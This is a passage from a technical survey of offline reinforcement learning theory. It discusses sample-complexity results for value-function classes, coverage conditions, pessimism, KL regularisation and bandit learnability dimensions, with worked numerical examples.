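These assumptions don't imply completeness, as a small example from the 2026 paper shows. In state s, going up gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 0. Going down gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state t worth 0.5. Both actions in s are therefore worth 1 under every policy. A single feature that equals 1 for both actions in s and 0.5 in t represents all these values with a weight of 1.

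Suppose the learner's weight for the second step is θ. The Bellman update gives 1 for going up and 0.5 + 0.5θ for going down. These differ unless θ = 1, but every linear function gives the two actions the same value, so the update of every wrong estimate lies outside F.

### Skipping states where the action hardly matters

In this example, the learner can treat both actions in s as "up". It loses nothing by doing so, because the choice in s doesn't affect the return. The update is then 1 for both actions.

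The general method uses the range of a state, which is the most that the choice of action there can change the value under any policy. Tkachuk and colleagues credit Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) with observing that if a process has linear values for all policies, skipping its low-range states makes it approximately a linear Markov decision process. Completeness then holds for a linear class with larger weights.

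A comparison of two policies that differ only in one next state s′ shows why. One takes the best action in s′ and the other takes the worst. Their values at an earlier pair (s, a) differ by the probability of moving from (s, a) to s′, multiplied by the difference between their values in s′. Both value functions are linear in the features, so this product is linear too. Dividing it by the difference in s′ shows that the transition probability is also linear. The states to skip are those where this difference is close to zero, because dividing by it gives enormous weights, or exactly zero, because the comparison then gives no information about the transition.

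Skipping states whose range is below α loses at most α per step. With 20 steps and α = 0.005, the total loss is at most 0.1. A smaller α reduces this loss but requires larger weights.

To skip a state, the learner follows the recorded episode through it. The regression target is the sum of the recorded rewards up to the first state that isn't skipped, plus the current value estimate at that state. The learner skips states near the threshold with a probability between 0 and 1.

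Suppose the rule always skips the first state after the current one, skips the second with probability 0.7, and never skips the third. The recorded rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and the estimated values of the second and third states are 2 and 1.5. The target is 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 2) + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.5) = 2.23. It can't be computed from a separate transition, which ends at the first of these states.

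The learner doesn't know the ranges, but about Hd² numbers are enough to describe a suitable skipping rule. For every possible rule, the learner works backwards from the last step to find the weights that are plausible given the data. It rejects the rule if these weights give values that differ too much at the recorded states. The correct rule passes this test with high probability. The learner then picks the remaining rule with the highest estimated return. Because the data cover every policy, the remaining estimates are accurate, and none can exceed the optimal return by much.

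Evaluation can't choose the skipping rule with the highest estimate, because the target policy may be mediocre. A skipping rule in effect replaces the target policy with one that follows the behaviour policy in skipped states, so the learner has to know the behaviour policy to compute the replacement. For each surviving rule, the evaluation method measures how much the replacement changes the estimated value of the chosen actions and averages the change over the recorded states. It then picks the rule with the smallest average. Evaluation needs about C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories.

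### Finding the policy in polynomial time

Both methods search over all skipping rules, and Tkachuk and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do this. For policy learning, Zheng (2026) removed the need for this search in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*. The algorithm makes one pass from the last step to the first and solves one convex regression per step. Its running time is polynomial in the horizon, the number of features, the number of actions, the concentrability and 1/ε. It doesn't require the behaviour policy as input.

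The algorithm uses its uncertainty to decide which states to skip. For each state, it computes a width W that bounds the error of the state's fitted action values. If the best and worst fitted values differ by at least 2W, it stops at that state and uses the best fitted value minus W as the continuation value. Otherwise it skips the state and continues along the recorded trajectory.

For example, suppose the fitted values of two actions are 3 and 1, and W = 0.5. The true value of the first action is then at least 2.5, and that of the second is at most 1.5. The continuation value, 2.5, therefore lies between the two true values, so some random mixture of the actions has an expected value of exactly 2.5. If the true values are 2.8 and 1.2, the mixture takes the first action about 81% of the time.

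The average regression target is thus the exact value of a real policy, which mixes actions in this way where the algorithm stops and follows the behaviour policy elsewhere. The learner never has to compute this policy. The policy only has to exist, because its value function is then linear by assumption and the next regression can represent it. The errors of later regressions therefore don't bias the earlier ones, whereas in the construction of Wang and colleagues the error doubled at every step.

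Zheng's explicit sample size is of order C·H⁷·d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is smaller than the previous bound by a factor of C²d. It also depends only logarithmically on the permitted size of the weights.

A second version needs less coverage, requiring only that, for every direction v in feature space, the mean square of v·φ under any policy be at most C times its mean square in the data. If B bounds the length of the weight vectors, about CH³d(B² + H²d)/ε² trajectories suffice. The linear form can also be slightly wrong, since an error of up to η adds at most 54H√(Cd)·η to the loss.

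Wang and colleagues assume feature coverage with a smallest eigenvalue of 1/d, which implies this condition with C = d. In their setting, where every policy's value is linear, finding a good policy can require exponentially many separate transitions from an arbitrary distribution, but polynomially many trajectories are enough if the weights are of moderate size. So a characterisation should include how the data were collected and recorded, at least for linear classes.

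### One realizable policy or all of them

These positive results don't contradict the reduction of Jia and colleagues. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because the data in their example cover every policy. The reduction preserves this coverage up to a polynomial factor, since redrawing a state and then following some policy is like following the behaviour policy up to that step and then switching to that policy.

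The difference lies in what F contains. In their example, F gives x and y the same value, although the target action leads from x to y and from y to z. If the choice of action in the next step's y affects the return under some policy, changing only that choice changes the value of the target action in x but not in y. A class that contains the value functions of the policies before and after this change has to distinguish x from y, so the learner no longer has to pool them. If the choice never affects the return, the learner can skip that y.

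The three-step example also becomes easy if F contains every policy's value, even with separate transitions. Under the policy that always takes the third action at the end, the middle states in A are worth 1/2 and those in B are worth 1, so F has to reveal the two groups.

### When only the total reward is recorded

The methods for linear values use the reward at every step, but many datasets record only the outcome of each episode, such as whether a patient recovered. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies trajectories that each come with one number, whose expected value is the episode's total reward.

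The algorithm looks for a reward function whose sum along each trajectory matches the recorded number, and it evaluates policies pessimistically. It requires a reward class that contains the true reward function, and a value class that can represent the value of every candidate policy and is complete under every candidate reward function. About C·H⁴/ε² trajectories then suffice, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the single-policy concentrability of the best candidate policy. In the worst case, on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary, even with deterministic transitions and C at most 2.

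A rough calculation explains the fourth power. Suppose one of two actions at each step gives δ more reward on average, and the recorded number is always 0 or H. Its standard deviation is of order H, so identifying the better action at a step takes on the order of H²/δ² trajectories. Guessing at every step loses reward on the order of Hδ. Setting this loss equal to ε gives δ of order ε/H, so the number of trajectories is of order H⁴/ε².

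With 20 steps and ε = 1, this comes to 160,000 trajectories, compared with 400 if the data include a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. If the recorded number is the exact sum of 20 such independent rewards, it is less noisy, and the same calculation gives 8,000. So part of the increase comes from allowing very noisy totals. Ren and Xie also show that comparisons between pairs of trajectories can replace the totals, with the same dependence on H and C up to constants that depend on how people make the comparisons.

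The number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, if the objective isn't a sum over steps. Ren and Xie prove that when an episode succeeds only if every step does, learning can take on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and constant concentrability. For example, let each of 20 steps have one state and two actions, only one of which succeeds. A behaviour policy that picks each action with equal probability has a concentrability of 2, but only about one episode in a million succeeds. If the data recorded whether each step succeeded, a single trajectory would be enough.

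Ren and Xie assume completeness, so their guarantee doesn't cover classes that merely contain every policy's value. The skipping methods don't apply directly either, because their targets require the sum of rewards over part of an episode.

### Combinations still undecided

The table shows what is known when the data are trajectories with a reward at every step and F isn't assumed to be complete.

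| F contains | Data cover | Task | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q^π of the target policy | every policy | evaluation | can be exponential |
| every Q^π, linear class | every policy | evaluation | polynomial, with a known behaviour policy |
| every Q^π, linear class | every policy | policy learning | polynomial, also in running time |
| every Q^π, general finite class | every policy | policy learning | polynomial in \|F\|, undecided for log\|F\| |
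| Q* | every policy | policy learning | undecided |
| every Q^π, linear class | one good policy | policy learning | undecided |

The 2026 paper by Tkachuk and colleagues has a similar table that lists two of these cases as impossible. For general classes that contain every policy's value, it cites Foster and colleagues, but their theorem concerns separate transitions and uses a class of only two functions. Using these two functions as features gives a linear class with d = 2, for which trajectories suffice. Any finite class of m functions likewise gives a linear class with m features, so a number of trajectories polynomial in m is enough. It is unknown whether a number polynomial in log m is enough.

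For classes that contain only Q*, the table cites the lower bound from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. That bound holds for trajectories, but the data are only guaranteed to cover the optimal policy. They can't cover every policy well, because the class in the theorem is complete, and fitted Q-iteration would succeed with a complete class and such data.

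In the last row of the table, the data cover only one good policy. For this case, Che lists a positive result for linear Markov decision processes, which are complete, but none for classes that merely contain every policy's value. The existing proofs for such classes don't extend to this case because they require accurate estimates along the learned policy's trajectories.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the links between steps. Trajectories are admissible data, whereas the lower bounds of Wang and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues for classes that contain every policy's value function allow other distributions. Tkachuk and colleagues think separate transitions with the same frequencies as in the trajectories are probably not enough, but they don't prove it.

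## Classes for the optimal value function with data on one good policy

Fitted Q-iteration works with a class chosen to represent Q*, provided the class is complete under the optimality operator T and the data cover every policy. Bellman-consistent pessimism needs data on only one good policy, but its class must be closed under the operators T^π of individual policies. Ideally, the weaker requirement from each result would be enough, namely a class that contains Q* and is complete under T, and data that cover π*. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, by Liu, Snyder and Wei, proves that these conditions are not enough and identifies several extra conditions that suffice when added to them.

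### A value function that is almost known in advance

The previous section used a simplified version of their hard problem, in which one first action leads to a random state in group A, the other to one in group B, and each group to its own end state. In the full version, each group has m states, and the two first actions are called u and v. The one that leads to A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the one that leads to B gives it with probability 1/2 + Δ. The middle states give no reward, and the end states have three actions:

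| | z | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state after A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| End state after B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In half of the environments, x and y swap rewards. Either u or v can lead to A, so there are four families of environments. Each family contains one environment for every way of dividing the 2m middle states into two groups. The optimal policy first takes whichever of u and v leads to B, then takes z, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. The behaviour policy chooses u and v equally often and always takes z at the end, so the concentrability of π* is 2.

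F contains four functions, which combine two possibilities for the first step (u has value 3/2 and v has value 3/2 + Δ, or the reverse) with two for the last step (the table, or the table with x and y swapped). All four assign 1 to every middle state, because the best action in either end state gives 1. F therefore contains Q* in every environment. It is also complete, because updating either last-step function gives 1 at every middle state, and updating that middle-step function gives the first-step reward plus 1.

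At the state-action pairs in the data, the four functions differ by at most Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the learner knows Q* to within 0.01 at these pairs before reading any data. But it doesn't know what its own policy will earn. The first action that leads to A is worth 3/2 only if the learner knows whether x or y gives the reward of 1. It doesn't, and guessing would earn −1/2 on average, so its best choice after A is z, which earns nothing. Choosing the wrong first action therefore loses 1 + Δ, and tossing a coin between u and v loses about 0.505 on average.

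As in the simplified version, the groups differ in value under the policy "always take z", but T uses the value of the best next action, so completeness doesn't reveal the groups.

The learner can find the right first action in two ways. It can compare the average rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Or it can wait for two records that share a middle state, as in the construction with planted states, which takes on the order of √|S| records for |S| states. To get within ε of the optimal return, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

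(1/ε) · min{ √|S|, 1/Δ² }

records. With Δ = 0.01 and a hundred million states, both terms in the minimum are 10,000, so the bound is of order 10,000/ε. At 10,000 first-step records, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of 0.01, and the learner picks the right action about 84% of the time. At 10,000 records from each of the first two steps, it can expect one coincidence. The factor 1/ε comes from an extra first step that enters the hard process with probability 4ε, so that most records are useless. (The constants in the proof are much weaker. For ε = 1/4, they guarantee only that about 155 records per step are necessary.)

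In a bandit, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ lowers the value obtained by only Δ, so on the order of 1/ε² records are enough however small Δ is. Here the same mistake lowers it by about 1/2.

All the environments share one class F and one data distribution, so this one pair meets all three conditions, yet every algorithm fails on it. Song and colleagues made a similar claim in 2022, but Liu, Snyder and Wei point out that the earlier argument applied only to particular algorithms. The redrawing trick of Jia and colleagues extends the bound to whole trajectories, with 2^H as a third term in the minimum and a polynomial factor in H.

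The bound also partly answers the question left open about density ratios. Chen and Jiang's weaker condition only requires the weight class W to contain a function that gives the same average Bellman errors as the true ratio. Two weight functions are enough to meet this condition in all four families. One doubles the first-step records of u and drops those of v, and the other does the reverse. So a value class containing Q*, a W that meets the weaker condition, and coverage of π* are not enough without a gap or regularisation. The argument no longer applies if W must contain the exact ratio, because W must then distinguish A from B.

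A gap doesn't help if the learner has to compete with a policy that isn't optimal. Suppose the average reward is always 0.6 for u and 0.5 for v, so the gap is 0.1. If u leads to B, going there and taking z earns 1.6. If u leads to A, the best policy that the data cover takes v and then z and earns 1.5. Until a coincidence occurs, the learner can't tell these two situations apart, and it loses at least 0.45 on average against the covered policy. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues avoids this problem only because it makes stronger assumptions about the class.

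### Two kinds of pessimism

Policy-centric pessimism finds each policy's lowest return over all plausible environments and picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. Xie and colleagues' method works this way. Value-centric pessimism picks the plausible value function with the lowest starting value and acts greedily with respect to it, as Chen and Jiang's 2022 learner does.

Value-centric and policy-centric pessimism can disagree even in a bandit. Suppose the data are consistent with two value functions. In the first, action x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Value-centric pessimism picks the second function, because its best value is lower, and takes y. If the first function is correct, this loses 1. Policy-centric pessimism compares the worst cases, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and takes x, which loses at most 0.02.

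Value-centric pessimism is common with classes built for Q* because such a class F doesn't contain the return of an arbitrary policy. Each function in F gives only the return of its greedy policy in an environment where that function is the optimal value function. Liu, Snyder and Wei avoid this limitation by considering all environments whose optimal value function is plausible. Every policy has a definite return in each of these environments, even though F doesn't contain it.

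### Separating the decision from the estimation

Their method first uses the data to narrow F down to a set of plausible functions. The learner then plays a game against an opponent. The learner picks a distribution ρ over policies, and the opponent picks an environment M whose optimal value function is in the plausible set. The opponent wants the learner to lose as much as possible compared with the optimal policy π_M of that environment, but it pays a penalty if plausible functions have large Bellman errors along the route of π_M. The value of the game is the offline robust decision-estimation coefficient, or Ordec:

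Ordec = min over ρ, max over M of { J_M(π_M) − E[J_M(π)] − γ · max over f of D(f, M, π_M) }.

Here J_M(π) is the return of π in M, the expectation is over policies π drawn from ρ, and γ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. D(f, M, π_M) is the square of the total average Bellman error of f in M when π_M chooses the actions.

The guarantee follows in one step. If the plausible set contains Q*, the opponent could have picked the true environment, so the learner's loss there minus the penalty is at most Ordec. Therefore

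loss ≤ Ordec + γe,

where the estimation error e is the largest D of any plausible function in the true environment along π*. A second version of the coefficient divides the loss by the square root of D instead of subtracting a penalty. If R is the value of that game, the loss is at most R√e.

In the hard problem with Δ = 0.01, all the difficulty is in the decision. The estimation error is only 0.0001 while all four functions remain plausible, but Ordec is at least 0.505 − 0.0001γ, so the two parts of the bound add up to at least 0.505 for every γ.

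An example with three actions shows how the coefficient can favor a cautious choice. Suppose x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, or the reverse, while z is worth 0.99 in both cases. A value-centric learner takes x or y and may lose 1, while taking z loses only 0.01 in either case. In either environment, one of the two functions is off by 1 on the value of the best action, so the opponent's penalty is γ. Ordec is therefore at most 0.01 − γ. Adding γ·1 for the estimation error guarantees a loss of at most 0.01, even though the learner never finds out which function is true.

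The idea comes from online learning, where the learner can experiment. The online coefficient measures the discrepancy along the policy the learner tries, because running that policy produces data that could expose a false hypothesis. An offline learner's policy produces no data, so the discrepancy is measured along π_M instead. This heavily penalizes the opponent for choosing environments whose best policy goes where the plausible functions disagree, so the learner isn't penalized for missing a good action that the data don't cover.

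The rule requires searching over all policies and all compatible environments, so it is useful for working out how many records are needed but not as a practical algorithm.

### When the decision is easy

The first sufficient condition is an action gap, as in Chen and Jiang's 2022 result. If Q* has a gap of at least Δ, then

Ordec ≤ H²/(2γΔ²) + γe.

The proof relies on Ordec being a minimum over all policies. The learner doesn't know π*, but the minimum is small if π* does well against every opposing environment M. In M, π* loses at most H in value at each state where its action differs from π_M's, and the Q* values of the two actions differ by at least Δ. If there are many such states, then either Q* has a large average Bellman error in M along π_M, which increases the penalty, or the optimal value function of M has a large average Bellman error in the true environment along π*, which is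 part of e.

With the best choice of γ, which depends on the gap, the total loss is at most 2H√e/Δ. If the gap is unknown, the learner can use γ = H/√e, and the bound becomes H√e(2 + 1/(2Δ²)). For a gap of 0.1, this bound is 2.6 times as large, and the learner needs about seven times as many records to offset the increase. For a gap of 0.01, it needs about 625 times as many. But unlike Chen and Jiang's method, this one doesn't require testing policies in the real environment when the gap is unknown.

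An action gap is impossible if actions vary continuously, since there are always actions almost as good as the best one. The second condition replaces the gap with curvature. Suppose Q* is linear in known features, and choosing a feature vector at distance r from the best one lowers the value by at least κr^β. If the actions are the points of a disc and the value is linear in the position, the best action is on the edge, and moving a distance r away lowers the value by at least a constant times r², so β = 2. If the actions fill a polygon and the best one is a corner, β = 1. Liu, Snyder and Wei also assume that the value functions of all policies change smoothly with the features, and they bound Ordec by a term of order γ^(−1/(2β−1)) plus γe. With the best γ, the loss is of order e^(1/(2β)), which is √e for the polygon and the fourth root of e for the disc.

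### Regularised objectives

The third condition changes the objective by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each step. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref, where the divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over actions drawn from π. The optimal policy is then unique and gives positive probability to every action that the reference policy might take.

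In the hard problem, this removes the difficulty whether or not the reference policy ever takes x and y at the end. If it always takes z, the objective rules out x and y. The middle states in A are then worth 0 and those in B are worth 1, so a class that contains the regularised Q* reveals the groups. If the reference policy sometimes takes x and y, so does the optimal policy, and data without x and y no longer cover the optimal policy.

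For KL regularisation, the ratio version of the coefficient is at most 3(1 + 4H/α)(1 + H³/α), regardless of the gap. The loss is therefore of order √e, so when the estimation error e is of order 1/n, the number of records needed grows like 1/ε². Liu, Snyder and Wei compare this with the 1/ε⁴ that Uehara and colleagues obtained in 2023. Their bound also doesn't require the behaviour policy to be the reference policy, and doesn't depend polynomially on the number of actions. But part of the improvement comes from measuring the loss by the regularised return. When they measure it by reward alone, as Uehara and colleagues did, their bound also grows like 1/ε⁴. The constants are also large: with ten steps and α = 1, the bound on the coefficient is about 123,000, and the number of records grows with its square.

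In simpler settings, regularisation allows even faster rates, of order 1/ε. Suppose two actions have the same reward, the reference policy tosses a fair coin, and α = 1. A learner that overestimates one action by 0.1 chooses it 52.5% of the time, and its regularised return falls by only about 0.00125. Collecting a hundred times as many records reduces the estimation error by a factor of ten and this loss by a factor of a hundred. The argument of Liu, Snyder and Wei doesn't achieve this rate because it bounds the divergence from the optimal policy by the average Bellman error, which is of order 1/√n, rather than by its square.

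Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove a rate of 1/ε for finite state spaces with several steps and data that cover the regularised optimal policy. Their algorithm is Q-learning, which goes through the trajectories and updates the value of one state-action pair at a time. With η = 1/α, S states, A actions and concentrability C, it needs on the order of

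ηH⁷SAC/ε

trajectories if it is pessimistic. A version without pessimism also achieves 1/ε, but its bound is larger by a factor of H·e^(ηH(H+1)). With ten steps and η = 0.1, this factor is about 600,000. So regularisation can replace pessimism as far as the dependence on ε is concerned, though the resulting guarantee is much weaker.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* gives a similar result for one-step problems, including general reward classes, when the two policies are swapped in the divergence. Its lower bounds show that the rate returns to 1/ε² when regularisation is weak. This matters if the aim is the unregularised optimum, because getting within ε of it generally requires η to grow like 1/ε, which turns a bound of order η/ε into one of order 1/ε².

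### When the data narrow down Q*

Any condition that makes the estimation error e small can be combined with any of the three conditions on the decision. One possibility is completeness under T, with a second class G for the updates. The learner then tests functions as in Bellman-consistent pessimism, with T in place of T^π. The estimation error is then of order CH³ log(|F||G|)/n, where C is the concentrability of π*. With a known gap Δ, this gives a sample complexity of order

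CH⁵ log(|F||G|)/(Δ²ε²).

The lower bound has the same dependence on Δ when there are enough states, but it grows only like 1/ε.

A class that contains the density ratio of π* also gives an estimation error of order 1/n. The third possibility is low Bellman rank, a standard assumption in online learning. It means that the average Bellman error of a function f along a policy π is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, X(π) for the policy and W(f) for the function. If the average Bellman error of f is zero along d policies whose vectors X(π) are linearly independent, it is zero along every policy.

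To use this, the learner needs an unusual kind of data, in which each data point consists of two independent transitions of a policy drawn from some distribution. For each policy, the product of the two Bellman errors averages to the square of the policy's average Bellman error. Coverage is also defined over policies instead of states, with coefficient X(π*)ᵀΣ⁻¹X(π*), where Σ is the average of X(π)X(π)ᵀ over the policies drawn. The estimation error is then of order 1/√n.

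The table gives the power of 1/ε in the number of records that follows from each combination, with γ chosen as well as possible.

| Condition for the decision | Completeness or density ratios | Low Bellman rank, paired records |
|---|---|---|
| Action gap | 2 | 4 |
| Actions in a disc | 4 | 8 |
| Regularisation, regularised return | 2 | 4 |

Counting completeness and density ratios separately gives nine combinations. Researchers had previously studied two of them, density ratios with a gap and density ratios with regularisation.

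Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that even with low Bellman rank and a constant gap, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the horizon if the learner has single records instead of pairs, or if ordinary concentrability replaces the coverage of policy vectors. To prove this, they turn the evaluation problem of Jia and colleagues into a policy-learning problem. They subtract 10 from the reward of every action that the target policy doesn't take, which makes the target policy optimal. They also add a first choice between entering the process and receiving a fixed reward halfway between the two possible returns, so the learner can't choose well without evaluating the target policy.

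This construction also shows that learning a good policy can take on the order of 2^H admissible records even when F contains only two functions, one of which is Q*, and all-policy concentrability is of order H³. Jia and colleagues had left policy learning open. The conversion works for whole trajectories too, since it changes only known rewards and adds one step. Combined with Jia and colleagues' reduction, it settles a case the previous section listed as undecided by showing that if F is only assumed to contain Q*, no polynomial number of trajectories is enough in general, even when they cover every policy.

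### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one of the most widely used offline methods. It doesn't construct a plausible set. In the version that Liu, Snyder and Wei analyse, it picks the function f in F that minimises

average of [f(s) − f(s, a)] + λ · average of [f(s, a) − T̂f(s, a)]²

over the records, where f(s) is the value of acting optimally according to f and T̂f is the estimated Bellman update of f. The second term keeps f close to the Bellman equation. The first measures how much better f rates its own preferred action than the recorded one.

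The first term makes the method pessimistic. If the data come from a behaviour policy and f satisfies the Bellman equation, the starting value of f equals the behaviour policy's return plus the sum of these differences over the steps. In the two-step process from the first section, the behaviour policy has a return of 0.64. Under Q*, its actions fall short of the best ones by an average of 0.10 at the first step and 0.16 at the second. Adding these to 0.64 gives 0.90, the optimal return. Since the behaviour policy's return is fixed, making the differences small means choosing a function with a low starting value, so Conservative Q-Learning is a form of value-centric pessimism.

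With KL regularisation, a class that contains the regularised Q*, completeness and admissible data, the loss is at most of order

(H⁴/α²) · ( λH² log(|F||G|)/n + HC/λ ).

With the best λ, the number of records the guarantee requires grows like CH¹¹ log(|F||G|)/(α⁴ε²). Earlier analyses covered only finite state spaces. Value-centric pessimism does not worsen the rate here, because with regularisation both kinds of pessimism have the same upper bound. The guarantee does not cover the method without regularisation, where ties such as those in the hard problem can occur.

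### Why linear classes escape

For linear classes, completeness under T and coverage of one good policy are enough, even without a gap. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Golowich and Moitra (2024), proves this with a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm returns a policy that does nearly as well as any policy whose average feature vector the data cover, whether or not that policy is optimal.

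The reason is that a linear class contains small changes in every direction. Completeness means that for every weight vector θ there is a weight vector g(θ) with

E[max over a′ of φ(s′, a′)·θ] = φ(s, a)·g(θ).

If we replace θ with θ + tw for a small t, subtract the original equation, and divide by t, the left side tends to E[φ(s′, π_θ(s′))·w] as t goes to zero, where π_θ is the greedy policy for θ (ignoring ties). The right side is linear in φ(s, a) for every t, so its limit is too. Hence the update of any linear function w under π_θ is linear. Completeness under the optimality operator T therefore implies closure under T^π for every greedy linear policy π, so the learner can evaluate all these policies and use policy-centric pessimism.

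In the hard problem, F has no functions near these four to compare them with. If F also contained averages, it would not be complete. The average of the two last-step functions gives x and y a value of −1/2 after A and −1 after B, and leaves z at 0 and 1. Its best action is z in both end states, so its update is 0 for the middle states in A and 1 for those in B. A complete linear class must therefore have features that separate the groups, and the learner can then tell which first action is safe.

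A linear class is rarely exactly complete. The inherent Bellman error measures how far the update of a linear function can be from the nearest linear function. With an inherent Bellman error of b, the guaranteed loss of Golowich and Moitra is at most

coverage × a polynomial in d and H × (√b + 1/√n).

The square root is unavoidable, even with two features, two steps and four actions. In the simplest example, the two actions at the last step have feature vectors close to (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The second feature has a known reward weight of 1, and the first has a weight of +1 or −1, but the data don't show which. Choosing between the actions with equal probability gives an expected reward of about 1. A learner that maximises the known part of the reward chooses based on differences of order b in the second feature, so it may always take the action whose reward is about 0. Adding random noise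 to the weights before acting helps because small differences then hardly affect the choice. But the noise also obscures larger differences that matter in other states, and the best compromise is noise of order √b. An inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 can therefore reduce the expected reward by about 0.01.

With data that cover the whole state space, or with experiments, the loss grows only in proportion to b. The comparator in the proof of the lower bound isn't the optimal policy, and Golowich and Moitra left open whether the square root is necessary for competing with π*.

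### Does the coefficient mark the boundary?

The split between decision and estimation would become a characterisation if it had a matching lower bound. Online learning nearly has one. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, describe upper and lower bounds by Foster and colleagues that differ by a factor of the logarithm of the number of candidate environments. The lower bound captures the difficulty of deciding, and the extra factor comes from estimating the environment. For methods that estimate only value functions, they consider the relation between the difficulty of deciding and the difficulty of estimating largely unsolved.

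The offline lower bounds of Liu, Snyder and Wei apply to particular families of problems and are stated in terms of the horizon, the gap and the number of states, not Ordec. They don't show that a gap is necessary for every pair of F and μ. If an action has an exact copy with the same reward and the same next states, the gap is zero, but choosing the copy does no harm. Ordec handles this case correctly because it counts only ties that could harm the learner.

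But Ordec can also be large when learning is easy. One example is the hard problem with Δ = 0 and only ten middle states. A few dozen records show which states belong to which group and where u and v lead, so a learner that counts transitions soon finds the safe action. F now has two functions that differ only in the values of x and y, so data without x and y can't rule out either. The opponent may still choose any environment whose optimal value function is plausible, including environments the recorded transitions contradict. Ordec therefore stays at least 1/2 however many records there are, and no lower bound in terms of Ordec can hold for every class and data distribution.

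## Whether one dimension of the function class could decide learnability

Nguyen-Tang and Arora modelled their question on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a single number that depends only on the class. Bandits are the natural setting for testing whether such a number could determine offline learnability, because with one state and one decision, Bellman completeness requires nothing beyond realizability and a reward function describes the whole environment.

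### What counts as a dimension

To prove that a class of classifiers has Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension at least 3, it is enough to find three points and eight classifiers in the class that label them in all eight possible ways. Pseudo-dimension works the same way, except that each label is whether a function's value at a point is above or below a threshold set for that point. A dimension has finite character if finitely many points and functions are always enough to prove a lower bound on it.

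The idea comes from *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017). The learner gets a random sample from an unknown distribution and must pick, from a given family of sets, one with nearly the highest probability. If the family consists of all finite sets of whole numbers, the learner can output every number up to the largest one it has seen. After n draws, a new draw exceeds that number with probability at most 1/(n + 1). For finite sets of real numbers between 0 and 1, however, learnability depends on how large the infinity of the real numbers is, which the standard axioms of set theory don't settle. A dimension of finite character is one that can be checked using finite lists of points and functions. Those checks give the same results whatever the size of that infinity, so no such dimension can decide learnability here. The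 learner in this problem chooses no queries, so passive data alone don't guarantee that such a dimension exists.

### One extra arm

Suppose a bandit has a million arms (actions) with noiseless rewards. One arm has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and F contains one function for each possible best arm. A learner that tries the arms one by one needs about 950,000 queries to find the best arm with probability 95%. If the bandit also has an arm 0 whose reward is j/2,000,000 when arm j is best, a single query of arm 0 identifies the best arm, even though the functions in F are unchanged on the other arms.

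Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, use this idea to prove that no dimension of finite character decides bandit learnability without noise:

1. Take a class whose dimension is at least d. Some finite set of arms proves this.
2. Pick an arm outside that set. Under each function, change its reward to a code for that function's best arm.
3. The functions take the same values as before on the finite set, so the dimension is still at least d.
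4. The learner now needs at most two queries, one to read the code and one to check whether the arm it names pays more than the coded arm itself.

A class can therefore have an arbitrarily large dimension and still be easy. The theorem holds even for finite classes and, unlike the result of Ben-David and colleagues, doesn't depend on the sizes of infinite sets. The eluder dimension, a standard measure in the bandit literature, has finite character, so the theorem covers it. Examining a finite set of arms can show that part of a problem is complicated, but can't rule out another arm that reveals the answer.

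The coded arm works only if the learner can read its reward precisely. Brukhim and colleagues give a class with infinitely many arms that can be learned with one query when there is no noise, but not with any finite number of queries once there is any Gaussian noise. With K ordinary arms and noise of standard deviation 1, the learner needs on the order of K^(2/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 10,000 for a million arms. Querying arm 0 that many times leaves a few tens of thousands of candidates, which the learner then has to try.

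A class can be computationally hard to learn even if it needs very few queries. In another of their constructions, querying one arm reveals a logical formula, and querying the arm indexed by that formula's first solution reveals the best arm. Two queries are enough, but no learner can choose the second one in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Fitting a function to data is fast for this class, so the difficulty lies in choosing which arm to query.

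### The same arms with a fixed dataset

The theorem doesn't settle the offline question, because its learner chooses to query the coded arm. An offline learner can read the code only if the data include that arm. The table shows what a learner needs to find the winning arm among the million with 95% probability when there is no noise.

| | Learner chooses the arms | Data only from arm 0 | Data spread evenly over the other arms |
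|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 encodes the winner | 1 query | 1 record | about 3 million records |
| Arm 0 always pays 0 | about 950,000 queries | impossible | about 3 million records |

In the first row, the same class needs anywhere from one to three million records, depending on the data. In the middle column, with the same data distribution, one record is enough for the first class and no number is enough for the second. A characterisation of learnability must therefore consider the class and the data distribution together. Concentrability is again misleading, since it is infinite for the winning arm in both cells of the middle column.

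### Infinite pseudo-dimension with nothing to learn

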